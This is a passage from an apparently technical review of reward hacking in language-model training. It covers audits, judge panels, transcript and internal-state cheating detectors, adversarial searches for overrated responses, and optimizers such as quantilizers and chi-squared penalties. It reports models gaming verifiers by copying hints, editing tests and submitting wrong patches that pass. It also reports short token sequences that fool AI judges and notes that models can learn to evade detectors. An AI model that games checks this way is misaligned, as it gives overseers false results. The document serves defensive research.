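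The team proves that hacks become less common and right responses more common if the audits cover every hack the policy might produce and the correction outweighs the pressure from the reward. Under a further condition on the correction's strength, the hacked share decays exponentially towards a limit, which is lower when the correction is stronger. Audits that cover only some of the hacks can also work if those hacks are similar enough to the rest.

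On the simulated task with a neural-network policy, the projected correction made hacks rarer and correct responses more common throughout training. Without projection, the correction at first made both hacks and correct responses rarer. Ordinary training made hacks more common.

In the language-model test, whose uncorrected run was described earlier, Qwen2-0.5B had to replace each of six digits with a two-digit code. The verifier checked only the last two of the twelve output digits, and each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so the model could pass by copying the hint. The researchers deliberately taught the model to give right, hacked and rejected answers before reinforcement learning.

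| Training method | Accepted responses audited | Right answers | Hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Before reinforcement learning) | – | 30.5% | 39.1% |
| GRPO | None | 2.2% | 97.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | All | 97.2% | 1.7% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | All | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| GRPO with projected correction | One in four | 95.2% | 4.4% |
| GRPO with unprojected correction | One in four | 96.1% | 3.4% |

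Auditing one response in four took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. With full auditing, projection sped up early learning but did not improve the final result. After 5 of the 20 rounds, 85% of answers were right with projection and 66% without it. The test was favourable because more than half of the accepted responses were hacks at the start. If only 1% had been hacks, 72 audits would have included at least one hack about half the time.

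*Audit Where Hacks Pay* (2026) describes several ways to allocate a fixed number of audits during GRPO. In one, each accepted response has the same chance of an audit, and a caught hack receives a penalty large enough to offset the reward of the hacks that escape. For example, if an accepted response receives a reward of 1 and the developer audits one in ten, a caught hack must receive −9 for hacks to average 0. Another design audits the groups with the fewest accepted responses. In a group of eight, a passing program has an advantage of 2.65 if it is the only one to pass and 0.38 if seven pass, so a hack has about seven times as much effect in the first case.

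### Disagreement with a second reward

Trusted audits are expensive, so developers often compare the reward with a second one. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science questions, using an AI judge to check each response against a list of criteria. A panel of three stronger judges, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, checked the same responses. Every 25 steps, the researchers took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and calculated the fraction that all three panel judges rejected.

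| Training judge | Subject | False positives before training | New credits rejected by the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | 39%, rising to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The false-positive figures are fractions of all judgements, so they correspond to ε for individual criteria if the panel's majority vote is taken as the truth. Even before hacking grew, the model in training was gaining new credit from wrong judgements far more often than these rates suggest. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with GPT-4o-mini peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

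A panel cannot detect an error that it shares with the reward, and AI judges share many errors. Mahmoud's panel also used the same criteria as the training judge. In another comparison, where the training judge was stronger, judges using the criteria preferred the trained model, but judges without them preferred the original model. The trained model's responses covered more points but were less accurate, concise and relevant.

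Mahmoud and colleagues also propose a stopping signal that needs no panel. The model writes responses with the criteria in view, and the developer measures how much less probable those responses are when the model sees only the question. This gap tracked the panel's reward in all four runs, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's peak. However, the calculation uses only the policy, the prompts and the criteria, so Moya's theorem rules out any general guarantee, and the signal could fail in other runs without warning.

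Disagreement is also more informative for some responses than others. In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) trained two reward models on the same preferences in different orders. They then compared the models' disagreement with the score from a third model, which they used as the measure of true quality. The correlation was −0.05 on ordinary responses, so disagreement gave almost no information about their quality, but it was −0.70 on responses produced by a deliberate search for errors.

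### Searching for overrated responses

A deliberate search can find exploits that are too rare to appear in a sample. The simplest approach is to construct test responses of known quality, as Arunkumar and colleagues did in the tests before training described earlier. Those tests also revealed problems with a second verifier that ignored padding. It preferred the worse explanation 13% of the time and scored too high on average. Training against it later ended with a verifier score of 0.974 and a true score of 0.692.

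Constructed tests work only if the developer knows the right answers. In the same study, a verifier that lacked one rule of the access policy decided 10% of cases wrongly, and nobody could discover these errors without the complete policy.

A model trained to attack a reward model can find errors that nobody anticipated. Bukharin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a model to write responses that the targeted reward model scored highly and another reward model scored very low. An attack succeeded if the targeted reward model scored the new response above an ordinary one but a judge preferred the ordinary one.

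| Targeted reward model | Success rate, human judges | Success rate, DeepSeek-R1 as judge | Success rate, Llama 405B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron-4-340B-Reward | 79% | 76% | 82% |

Simply training for too long against the same reward models produced successful attacks only 18–24% of the time, as judged by humans. The search found a different weakness in each model: the first overrated responses that repeated the prompt, the second failed to penalize gibberish in the middle of long text, and the third gave high scores to text without punctuation. The low figure of 24% from Llama 405B may mean the attacks fooled the judge as well. The method also misses responses that both reward models overrate.

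Other searches replace the second reward model with a different source of information. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) trains a model on reversed preferences, so that it tends to write bad responses, and then steers it towards bad responses that the reward model scores highly. For SWE-bench Verified, where reference patches and bug reports define the right behaviour, Gupta and Joshi report that an attacker with one attempt found a wrong patch that passed for 18.4% of tasks. The rate given earlier, for repeated attempts, was 28.5%. They also describe a search through an AI judge's own likely outputs that found short token sequences with false-positive rates above 90% on 22 of 24 combinations of judge and dataset. More realistic additions to a response succeeded 27.5–58% of the time against judges based on Llama and at most 23% against those based on Qwen and Gemma.

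None of these success rates estimates ε, because the attacker does not sample from the base policy. But once a search has found a weakness, the developer can measure how often the base policy triggers it, for example by counting responses without punctuation. For a specific piece of text, the developer can calculate the probability by multiplying the model's token probabilities.

### Reading transcripts and internal states

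A coding agent that cheats often leaves evidence in its transcript, the record of its reasoning, commands and results. The outside information used to detect it is knowledge of what cheating looks like. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six inexpensive language models as detectors on 5,021 responses from existing datasets. The best two with complete results both had an AUC of 0.96, with false-positive rates of 2.2% and 3.5%. The four strongest models with complete results were 10.7–15.9 percentage points less accurate on transcripts with many steps and tool calls, mostly because they missed more of the cheating.

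When cheating is rare, even a small false-positive rate is a problem. If 0.1% of responses are contaminated, a detector with a false-positive rate of 2.2% raises about 22 false alarms for every real case, even if it catches every contaminated response. The developer also can't estimate ε from the fraction of responses flagged, because a small error in the assumed false-positive rate can be larger than ε. Flags are more useful for choosing what to audit. With a detector that catches every case, auditing 68 flagged responses would give a 95% chance of finding a contaminated one, compared with 2,995 responses chosen at random.

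Detection also depends on what evidence the transcript contains. *Terminal Wrench*, a dataset of agents cheating on command-line tasks, includes a version of each transcript without the agent's comments. *BenchShield*, a system for protecting benchmarks from cheating, tested a language model that saw the task, the transcript and the outcome but no records from the grading system.

| Detector | Evidence available | Result | Source |
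|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Transcript | AUC 0.96; 2.2% false positives | Quan and colleagues |
| GPT-5 Nano | Transcript | AUC 0.82; 35.3% false positives | Quan and colleagues |
| GPT-5.4 | Transcript with the agent's reasoning | Catches 82% with 5% false positives | *Terminal Wrench* (2026) |
| GPT-5.4 | Actions and their results only | Catches 44% with 5% false positives | *Terminal Wrench* |
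| A language model | Transcript and outcome, without grading records | Misses 65%; 62.5% false positives | *BenchShield* (2026) |

The last detector did worse than guessing. The researchers had determined the correct labels using the grader's source code, the record of how the outcome reached the reward, and the environment's configuration. An action such as editing a configuration file may be cheating in one environment and ordinary work in another, so a developer should give the detector this information where possible.

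Classifiers can also use a model's internal states as it writes. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, collected 173,561 attempts by Qwen3-8B at programming problems, many of which allowed it to edit the tests. Labels came from hidden tests and from GPT-5.4, which compared the original and final files. A classifier that combined internal states with features of the final files had an average AUC of 0.997 on new problems. This figure measures agreement with the labels, and GPT-5.4 had access to some of the same file features when assigning them. In a separate LLM-assisted audit, human reviewers agreed with 97% of the labels.

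The choice of training labels strongly affected detection. When the agent could edit the tests, classifiers trained only on successful cheating had AUCs of 0.13 to 0.65 for detecting attempts, successful or not, while classifiers trained on attempts had AUCs of 0.96 to 0.998. A failed attempt does not count towards ε because it earns no reward, but it shows that the policy already tries something that might later succeed.

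The researchers also used the classifier as a penalty during GRPO. With strong penalties, the proportion of passing solutions that cheated fell from 82–91% to 1–5%, and the classifier remained accurate as the policy changed. But training against a detector can teach a model to evade it, so a developer who does this still needs audits whose results don't affect the reward.

### From an audit to a decision

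The developer can combine these methods with the calculated tolerance as follows:

1. Calculate the break-even share, Δ/(Δ + L).
2. Score a large sample from the base policy and audit mostly the responses that optimization will favour. Search for overrated responses too, and measure how often the policy already produces them.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the contaminated share at the planned optimization strength. If it is not comfortably below the break-even share, carry out more audits, optimize less or repair the reward.
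4. During training, repeat the audit at each checkpoint with new responses.

For best-of-N, the developer can also choose the N that maximizes expected true value if ε is at its upper limit. In the earlier example with normal scores, this N is about 53 if the upper limit is 0.1%.

An audit during training measures only the current policy, but a limit on the KL divergence between checkpoints bounds how much the contaminated share can grow by the next one. Suppose an audit limits the contaminated share to 1% and the next stage moves the policy by 0.1 nats. By the data-processing inequality, the share can then be at most 8.1%. For the coding assistant, this is well below the break-even share of 37.5% for useless programs but above the 2.8% for programs that might delete the user's files. Staying below 2.8% would require a contaminated share of at most 0.03% at the checkpoint, and establishing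 that takes about 10,000 random audits that find no contamination. It would take less work to run the programs where they cannot delete anything.

Repeated audits raise the chance that at least one upper limit is too low. With 20 checkpoints and 95% confidence at each, that chance could reach 64%. To keep it below 5%, the developer needs 99.75% confidence at each checkpoint, which doubles the number of clean audits required.

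A clean audit early in training does not rule out hacking later. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists six runs with biases planted in the reward, in which hacking began at steps ranging from 68 to 478. In one run, even researchers who knew what the bias was could only narrow the start to between steps 301 and 443.

Training should stop when the upper limit on the contaminated share passes the break-even share, or when the average true value of audited responses stops rising while the proxy reward still rises. It should also stop when audits find the same exploit on several prompts, because no initial rate is known to be safe for an error that the policy can learn to trigger. The developer can then return to the last checkpoint that passed. In Mahmoud's medical run with GPT-4o-mini, the rule based on average true value would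 have pointed to a checkpoint near step 200, although the training judge's score was still rising.

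## Choosing an optimizer that tolerates more contamination

If audits show too much contamination for the planned optimization, the developer can repair the reward, optimize less, or change the optimization method. Some methods limit the density ratio, which caps how much more probable any response can become. Others limit the influence of very high scores, or combine several judges so that a few bad ones cannot determine the result. When the reward is sound, most of these methods yield less improvement than standard optimization would.

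This section uses the same example for each method. As before, the true values of ordinary responses follow a standard normal distribution, and their scores are correct. One response in a thousand is contaminated, with a true value of −5 and a score of 5, which is higher than almost every ordinary response's score. Best-of-N reaches its highest expected true value, 1.90, at N = 53. The theorems in this section are published, while the calculations for the example are short derivations.

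### Quantilizers

A quantilizer picks at random from the top-scoring fraction q of a trusted distribution. Jessica Taylor proposed the method in 2016, and *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates and extends Taylor's theorems. With q = 1 the quantilizer imitates the trusted distribution, and as q approaches zero it becomes a pure optimizer. To approximate q = 2% with a language model, a developer can draw 1,000 responses and return one of the top 20 at random.

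The worst-case guarantee follows from the density ratio, which is at most 1/q. If the proxy reward overrates responses by k on average under the base policy and never underrates any, then

expected true value ≥ expected proxy reward − k/q

In the example, contaminated responses are overrated by 10, so k = 0.01. With q = 2%, the average score is 2.57 and the average error is at most 0.5, so the average true value is guaranteed to be at least 2.07. It is exactly that, because all the overrated responses lie in the top 2%. No other q does noticeably better, and the result is slightly higher than for best-of-53.

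Best-of-50 has the same largest density ratio as this quantilizer but gains less from a clean reward (2.25 compared with 2.42). It tolerates slightly more contamination before losing its whole gain (0.74% compared with 0.68%), because some batches of 50 contain no contaminated responses even as these responses fill a steadily larger part of the quantilizer's top 2%.

Among policies with the same largest density ratio, the quantilizer has the highest average score. That ratio determines the worst-case error because an adversary who can choose where the error falls will put it all on the response whose probability rose by the largest factor, which makes the error k times the ratio. The essay *Another view of quantilizers* derives the policy with the best worst-case value, assuming only a limit on the average overrating. The solution is again a quantilizer, or taking no action if even the best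 guarantee is below zero.

These results require that the proxy does not underrate responses. Carey proves that if it can underrate them without limit, imitation gives the best guarantee, unless no response can be overrated by more than a modest amount, in which case full optimization does. The original guarantee fails because k is a net average, so heavy underrating of some responses can cancel out heavy overrating of others. A developer can restore it by counting underrated responses as having zero error when measuring k. The average overrating after selection is then at most k/q, and any underrating only makes the true result better than the bound.

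A more practical objection is that sampling from a safe fraction may improve expected true value very little. If contaminated responses in the example had a true value of −500, the best quantilizer would sample from a little more than half of the base distribution, raising expected true value only from −0.50 to −0.19. Quantilization works best when clearly better responses are common enough to reach with a moderate q.

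Carey tested the method on three simulated tasks whose proxy rewards could be exploited. In one, the agent was supposed to hop forward, but its proxy reward measured how far it leaned. The quantilizers, trained to imitate the highest-scoring human demonstrations, achieved more true reward than standard reinforcement learning in all three tasks, but did somewhat worse than plain imitation in two. The clear success was the hopping task with q = 1%, which left only about 38 demonstrations to learn from. The theoretical guarantee applied only to the pinball task, where quantilization did not beat imitation. A learned policy only approximates the quantilizer in the theorem, and errors in that approximation can lower true reward by more than the selection raises it.

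### Soft and hedged best-of-N

Soft best-of-N draws N responses and samples one of them with probability proportional to e^(λU), where U is the response's proxy reward. With λ = 0 the choice is random, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. Khalaf and colleagues use the term "hedging" for choosing λ or N so that optimization stops before the proxy reward becomes misleading.

If λ multiplies the raw score, soft selection gives little protection against an extreme exploit. Suppose a batch of 100 contains one contaminated response with a score of 5. With λ = 1, soft selection returns the contaminated response about 48% of the time, although the ordinary responses it returns have an average score of only about 1. With λ = 2, it returns the contaminated response about 97% of the time.

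The method does better if the developer replaces each score with its percentile under the base policy, as Khalaf's team does. A score of 5 and a score of 5,000 then have almost the same weight. In a large batch, the density ratio never rises much above λ. With λ = 53, the expected true value is about 1.9, the same as for best-of-53, and a larger batch no longer lowers it.

Khalaf and colleagues also propose Best-of-Poisson, which draws one response plus a Poisson-distributed number of extra responses with mean μ, and keeps the highest-scoring one. When scores are percentiles, its KL divergence is at most 0.007 nats higher than that of the ideal KL-penalized policy with the same average score. A developer can therefore try different KL penalties by changing μ, without training a model for each one.

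The tuning algorithm HedgeTune requires a set of responses with both proxy and true scores. For soft best-of-N, it searches for the λ at which selected responses with higher proxy scores no longer have higher true scores on average. In a synthetic test with 60,000 responses, the proxy ranked the top 5% in reverse order. With about 50 or more draws, the best λ gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-N.

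HedgeTune's calibration set has to include contaminated responses. With ε = 0.001, a random set of 500 responses has a 61% chance of containing none, and HedgeTune would then select much stronger optimization. The audits should therefore concentrate on high-scoring responses, as in the previous section. HedgeTune also assumes that true value changes direction only once as optimization increases. If it changes direction several times, HedgeTune may select the wrong turning point.

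The September 2026 theorem in *Swiss-Knife*, cited earlier for how easily a small bias can change the winner of hard selection, also covers soft selection. There, the paper first compares candidates in pairs, adds up each one's results as a rating, and samples using those ratings. The probability of any outcome then changes by at most

2(N − 1)G/(Ts) × the largest scoring error

where G is the steepest slope of the comparison function, T is the sampling temperature and s is a measure of uncertainty in the scores. With a logistic comparison function (G = ¼) and T = s = 1, the multiplier is 3 for seven candidates and 49.5 for 100. The bound becomes empty once the largest error passes 0.33 in the first case and 0.02 in the second. It limits the effect of small errors on every candidate, which hard selection can amplify when candidates nearly tie. It gives no useful protection against a rare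 error of size 10.

### Chi-squared and Rényi penalties

A KL penalty barely registers a very large density ratio on a rare response, because it averages logarithms. A chi-squared penalty charges for the average density ratio itself. Its divergence, χ², is that average under the optimized policy, minus 1. (Some papers include a factor of one half.)

For the earlier once-in-a-million exploit that training makes 10,000 times as probable, the KL divergence is only 0.08 nats, but χ² is about 100. The difference is even larger for the policies that produce catastrophic Goodhart. The one with a Student's t reward and a threshold of 1,000 standard deviations has a KL divergence of 0.014 nats and a χ² of about 4,700.

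Limiting χ² also limits the average error after optimization, by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality:

average |X| after optimization ≤ √((1 + χ²) × average X² under the base policy)

No comparable bound holds for KL when errors have heavy tails. The chi-squared bound needs only a finite mean squared error, so it covers the Student's t example. But one extreme enough exploit can still make the mean squared error very large.

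Rényi divergences form a family that includes both measures. The divergence of order α is

D_α = log(average of wᵅ under the base policy) / (α − 1)

where w is the density ratio. It approaches the KL divergence as α approaches 1, equals log(1 + χ²) at α = 2, and approaches the logarithm of the largest density ratio as α grows. Zhang and colleagues prove that, unless some fixed set of top-scoring responses already fits the budget, the best policy under a Rényi limit gives each response a density ratio proportional to

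(U − t)^(1/(α−1)) if its score U is above a threshold t, and zero otherwise

When α = 2, the density ratio rises linearly with the score above the threshold. As α grows, the exponent approaches zero, so the ratios of all responses above the threshold become nearly equal and the policy approaches a quantilizer. With a threshold of 1.2, a response scoring 5 gets 4.8 times the density ratio of one scoring 2 when α = 2, and 1.2 times when α = 10. A KL penalty with τ = 1.2 would give it 12 times the density ratio.

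Zhang's team also shows that a fixed Rényi budget limits how much the average score can rise, provided the probability of a score above x falls like exp(−x^θ) or faster for some positive θ. Many heavy-tailed distributions meet this condition, but Student's t does not. The training runs described earlier, in which Rényi penalties avoided the collapse seen with KL, used the same penalty coefficient for KL and for every Rényi order from 2 to 10. Since Rényi divergence never falls as the order rises, the higher orders were stricter penalties, which may account for part of the improvement.

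### Clipping the score

A simpler way to limit the effect of extreme scores is to clip them, replacing any score above a maximum with the maximum. If scores in the example are clipped at 3, a contaminated response gets the same score as the best 0.13% of ordinary ones. With a KL penalty of τ = 0.5, clipping raises the expected true value from −3.24 to 1.45.

If the developer lowers the maximum to 2 and makes the penalty very small, the policy approaches a quantilizer that samples from the 2.4% of base responses scoring at least 2. The expected true value is then 2.06. The penalty must stay above zero, because without it every response at the maximum has the same clipped score, and training could settle on an exploit.

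The next table compares five methods, each tuned to do about as well as possible when exploits score 5. The last column shows how they do with the same settings when exploits score 10.

| Method | What it limits | True value, clean reward | Exploits score 5 | Exploits score 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-53 | Largest density ratio | 2.27 | 1.90 | 1.90 |
| Quantilizer, top 2% | Largest density ratio | 2.42 | 2.07 | 2.07 |
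| KL penalty, τ = 1.2 | Average log density ratio | 0.83 | 0.58 | −3.52 |
| Chi-squared penalty, coefficient 0.03 | Average density ratio | 2.03 | 1.60 | 1.05 |
| KL penalty, τ = 0.4, scores clipped at 3 | Largest score and average log density ratio | 2.16 | 1.52 | 1.52 |

(The KL row ignores the very small penalties that, as calculated earlier, succeed only by finding ordinary responses about ten standard deviations above the mean.)

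Doubling the exploit's score does not affect the methods that depend only on rank, but the chi-squared penalty loses about a third of its gain and the KL penalty fails completely. All five methods achieve less than they could when the reward is clean, since a developer who knew it was clean could use best-of-1,000 and reach 3.24. The order of the methods is specific to this example, because ordinary scores are perfectly accurate here and the methods that use the size of a score cannot benefit from it.

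Clipping works only if exploits score above the good responses. On a test suite, a program with memorised answers gets the same maximum score as a correct program, so clipping would not help.

### Is best-of-N optimal?

Two recent papers reach apparently opposite conclusions about best-of-N, largely because they measure reward error differently. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) assumes a limit on the mean squared error under the base policy. It proves that best-of-N's regret, the amount by which its expected true value falls short of a target policy's, can grow like the square root of the product of N and the mean squared error. Even with the best N, the worst-case regret is larger than necessary.

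Suppose a reward has errors of size 1 on one response in 10,000, so its root-mean-square error is 0.01. If we ignore constants, logarithms and the difficulty of reaching the target policy, best-of-N with 22 draws has a worst-case regret of about 0.046, while the lowest possible worst-case regret is about 0.01.

Huang and colleagues propose an algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, that reaches this lower figure with about 100 draws. It samples from the chi-squared-penalized policy without training a model:

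1. Draw a batch of responses and use their scores to estimate the threshold t.
2. Draw a second batch and give each response a chance of acceptance proportional to how far its score exceeds t.
3. Return the first accepted response.

The number of draws and the strength of the penalty are separate settings, so drawing more responses does not push the policy further into the tail. With best-of-N, drawing more responses also makes selection more aggressive. Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-N with a well-chosen N is nearly optimal if the target policy's largest density ratio is bounded, but they expect that bound to be very high for realistic targets.

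Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, measure success by win rate, which is how often the selected response is truly better than a random one from the base policy. They measure reward error by how often the reward misranks a pair of base-policy responses. Under these definitions, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Sriraman and Block argue that these measures suit learned rewards better, because developers train reward models on comparisons and there may be no meaningful numerical value to recover.

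Rare errors matter much less under the second set of definitions. In the example, contaminated responses contribute 0.1 to the mean squared error, or 255 if their true value is −500. The pairwise error is about 0.2% in both cases, because contaminated responses appear in 0.2% of pairs and the measure ignores how much worse one response is than the other.

The choice of N also changes. Win rate is highest near N = 31, at about 94%. At N = 470, where expected true value has fallen back to the base policy's level, best-of-N still wins 62% of comparisons. If contaminated responses were worth −500, the win rate at N = 31 would still be about 94%, but expected true value would be about −13. Win rate is a reasonable goal if a bad answer only annoys the user, but the developer needs to use expected value if a bad answer might delete the user's files.

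The disagreement disappears when responses are either right or wrong, since win rate and expected true value then measure the same thing. Both papers also conclude that best-of-N eventually leads to reward hacking as N grows. Sriraman and Block instead propose sampling at random from the top 1/M of responses, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. Its guarantee does not get worse with more draws, although the developer still has to choose M. They also construct cases in which the chi-squared policy has a much lower win rate than the quantilizer, and note that well-tuned best-of-N mostly matched or beat the chi-squared policy in Huang's experiments.

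*From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes the chi-squared method as too conservative, because it penalizes every unusual response equally. The paper's method instead lowers the scores of responses on which the reward model is likely to be unreliable. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal features on typical responses. The network's prediction error on a new response indicates how unfamiliar that response is, and the method subtracts a multiple of this error from the response's score.

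With 512 answers per problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the method raised accuracy on GSM8K from 71.5% to 81.1%. On BigBench-Hard, a set of varied reasoning tasks on which the small network had not trained, accuracy rose from 1.7% to 11.0%. Ignoring the reward and choosing the most familiar response did better, at 22.1%. The reward model was therefore lowering accuracy on those tasks, and much of the benefit may come from typical answers tending to be right. The method should work poorly against exploits that the base policy produces often, since they would look familiar.

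### Medians over batches and judges

GRPO subtracts a group's average reward from each response's reward, so one extreme score can distort the advantages of all the others. *Adaptive Robust Estimator for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces this average with a more robust one. The method divides the batch into blocks, takes a weighted average of each block with less weight on outliers, and uses the median of those averages.

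Suppose seven ordinary responses have rewards of 1 to 7 and an exploit has 100. The average is 16, so even the best ordinary response has a negative advantage, −0.28, and training makes it less likely. Replacing the average with the median, 4.5, raises that response's advantage to +0.08, but also raises the exploit's from 2.64 to 3.00. Li and colleagues still divide by the usual standard deviation, which the exploit inflates, so the other advantages remain small.

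Robust normalization protects good responses from random outliers, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning an exploit. Li's team reports that it outperforms standard GRPO on mathematics and drone navigation, including with deliberately added noise. Those tests don't show whether the method helps against errors the policy can learn to trigger. The method also helps little with accept-or-reject rewards, which contain no extreme values.

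Taking the median score from several judges of the same response is more promising, because it can remove the exploit's high score. With nine judges, the median is the fifth-highest score. If four judges are wrong in any way, at least one of the five sound judges still scores at or above the median and at least one at or below it, so the median stays within the range of the sound judges' scores. Suppose five sound judges give a bad program 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, and four faulty ones give it 1. The mean is 0.58 and the median is 0.4. If one of the sound judges also became faulty, the median could jump to 1.

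A trimmed mean that drops the two highest and two lowest scores withstands two bad judges, and in this case it also gives 0.58. When every judge is sound and has independent, normally distributed errors, a median of nine is only about as precise as a mean of six. Trimming fewer scores loses less precision but tolerates fewer bad judges. Before combining scores, the developer should also put the judges on a common scale. *Swiss-Knife* proves that without this step, a judge's influence on a weighted average is proportional to its weight times the spread of its scores.

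If an exploit in the running example fooled at most four of nine judges and the others scored it correctly, the median would remove the contamination. The developer could then use best-of-1,000 and expect 3.24. If the exploit fooled five, the median would give no protection, so the benefit of using the median depends on whether the judges make the same mistakes.

Available evidence suggests they often do. In the study mentioned earlier from Gupta and Joshi's survey, nine leading AI judges were worth only about two independent votes. Under the standard formula, n votes with an average correlation of c are worth n/(1 + (n − 1)c) independent votes, so the nine judges would have an average correlation of about 0.44.

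That correlation removes most of the benefit. If each judge accepts a wrong response 10% of the time and the errors are independent, at least five of nine accept it only 0.09% of the time. With a correlation of 0.44, the figure rises to 7.5% under the beta-binomial, a standard model of correlated votes. Optimization could raise it further by finding responses that fool the whole panel. Combining different kinds of evidence, such as tests, a proof checker and a judge that sees a reference answer, would help more than adding similar judges.

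### Optimizing for the worst plausible reward

A developer can also accept that the true reward is uncertain and look for a policy that does well under every plausible version of it. Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, consider all true rewards whose correlation with the proxy is r under the base policy. If both rewards are rescaled to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under that policy, the worst of them gives the optimized policy an expected true value of

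r × Ū − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − Ū²)

where Ū is the policy's average proxy reward. The first term is what the correlation predicts, and the second grows as the policy moves away from the base policy. Maximizing this expression gives the best worst-case improvement. If the policy produces anything that the base policy never does, no guarantee is possible, since the correlation contains no information about such responses.

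In the running example, r is 0.95. The policy with the best guarantee is assured an expected true value of 1.13 and achieves 1.53. Both are below the quantilizer's 2.07, partly because this method guards against many errors besides the one in the example. If r were 1, the penalty would be zero, so the method loses no true value when the reward is clean and the developer knows it.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on simulated traffic control, pandemic policy, glucose monitoring and plant watering, and on a language model. They compared it mainly with ORPO, an earlier method that subtracts a multiple of √χ² from the proxy reward. Policies trained with the new method had better worst-case results and remained competitive on the true reward. In the language-model test, an ensemble of reward models raised the true reward only slightly and had a worse worst case than the new method. This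 fits the evidence that similar judges share errors.

The main measure favours the paper's method, which optimizes worst-case reward. The paper also left out runs that reached situations the base policy never visits, and reported the frequency of those situations separately. Part of the improvement came from estimating density ratios more carefully, which also helped ORPO. A broader test on traffic and pandemic control sampled 1,000 possible true rewards at each of several correlations. The paper's policies had higher average results and less variation across a wide range of them.

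The method has three main costs:

- It needs a second network to estimate density ratios, with many more updates than ORPO normally uses. The bound on the estimation error shrinks with the fourth root of the sample size, so halving it takes 16 times as much data.
- It can be too cautious, because some of the rewards it guards against are implausible. A second version considers only weighted sums of known features, such as commute time and acceleration. This version also shows which features a policy neglects, but it did worse when the true reward used a feature that was missing from the list.
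- The developer has to choose r. Liu and colleagues tried several values for each task and kept the one with the best worst-case result, which ranged from 0.3 to 0.9. For the language model they used 0.4, which makes the penalty about seven times as strong, relative to the reward, as r = 0.95 does.

Rare contamination makes r especially hard to estimate. If the contaminated responses in the example were worth −500, the true correlation would be about −0.09, and optimizing the proxy at all would be a mistake. A random audit of 500 responses would have a 61% chance of including no contaminated responses, and the estimated correlation would then be 1.
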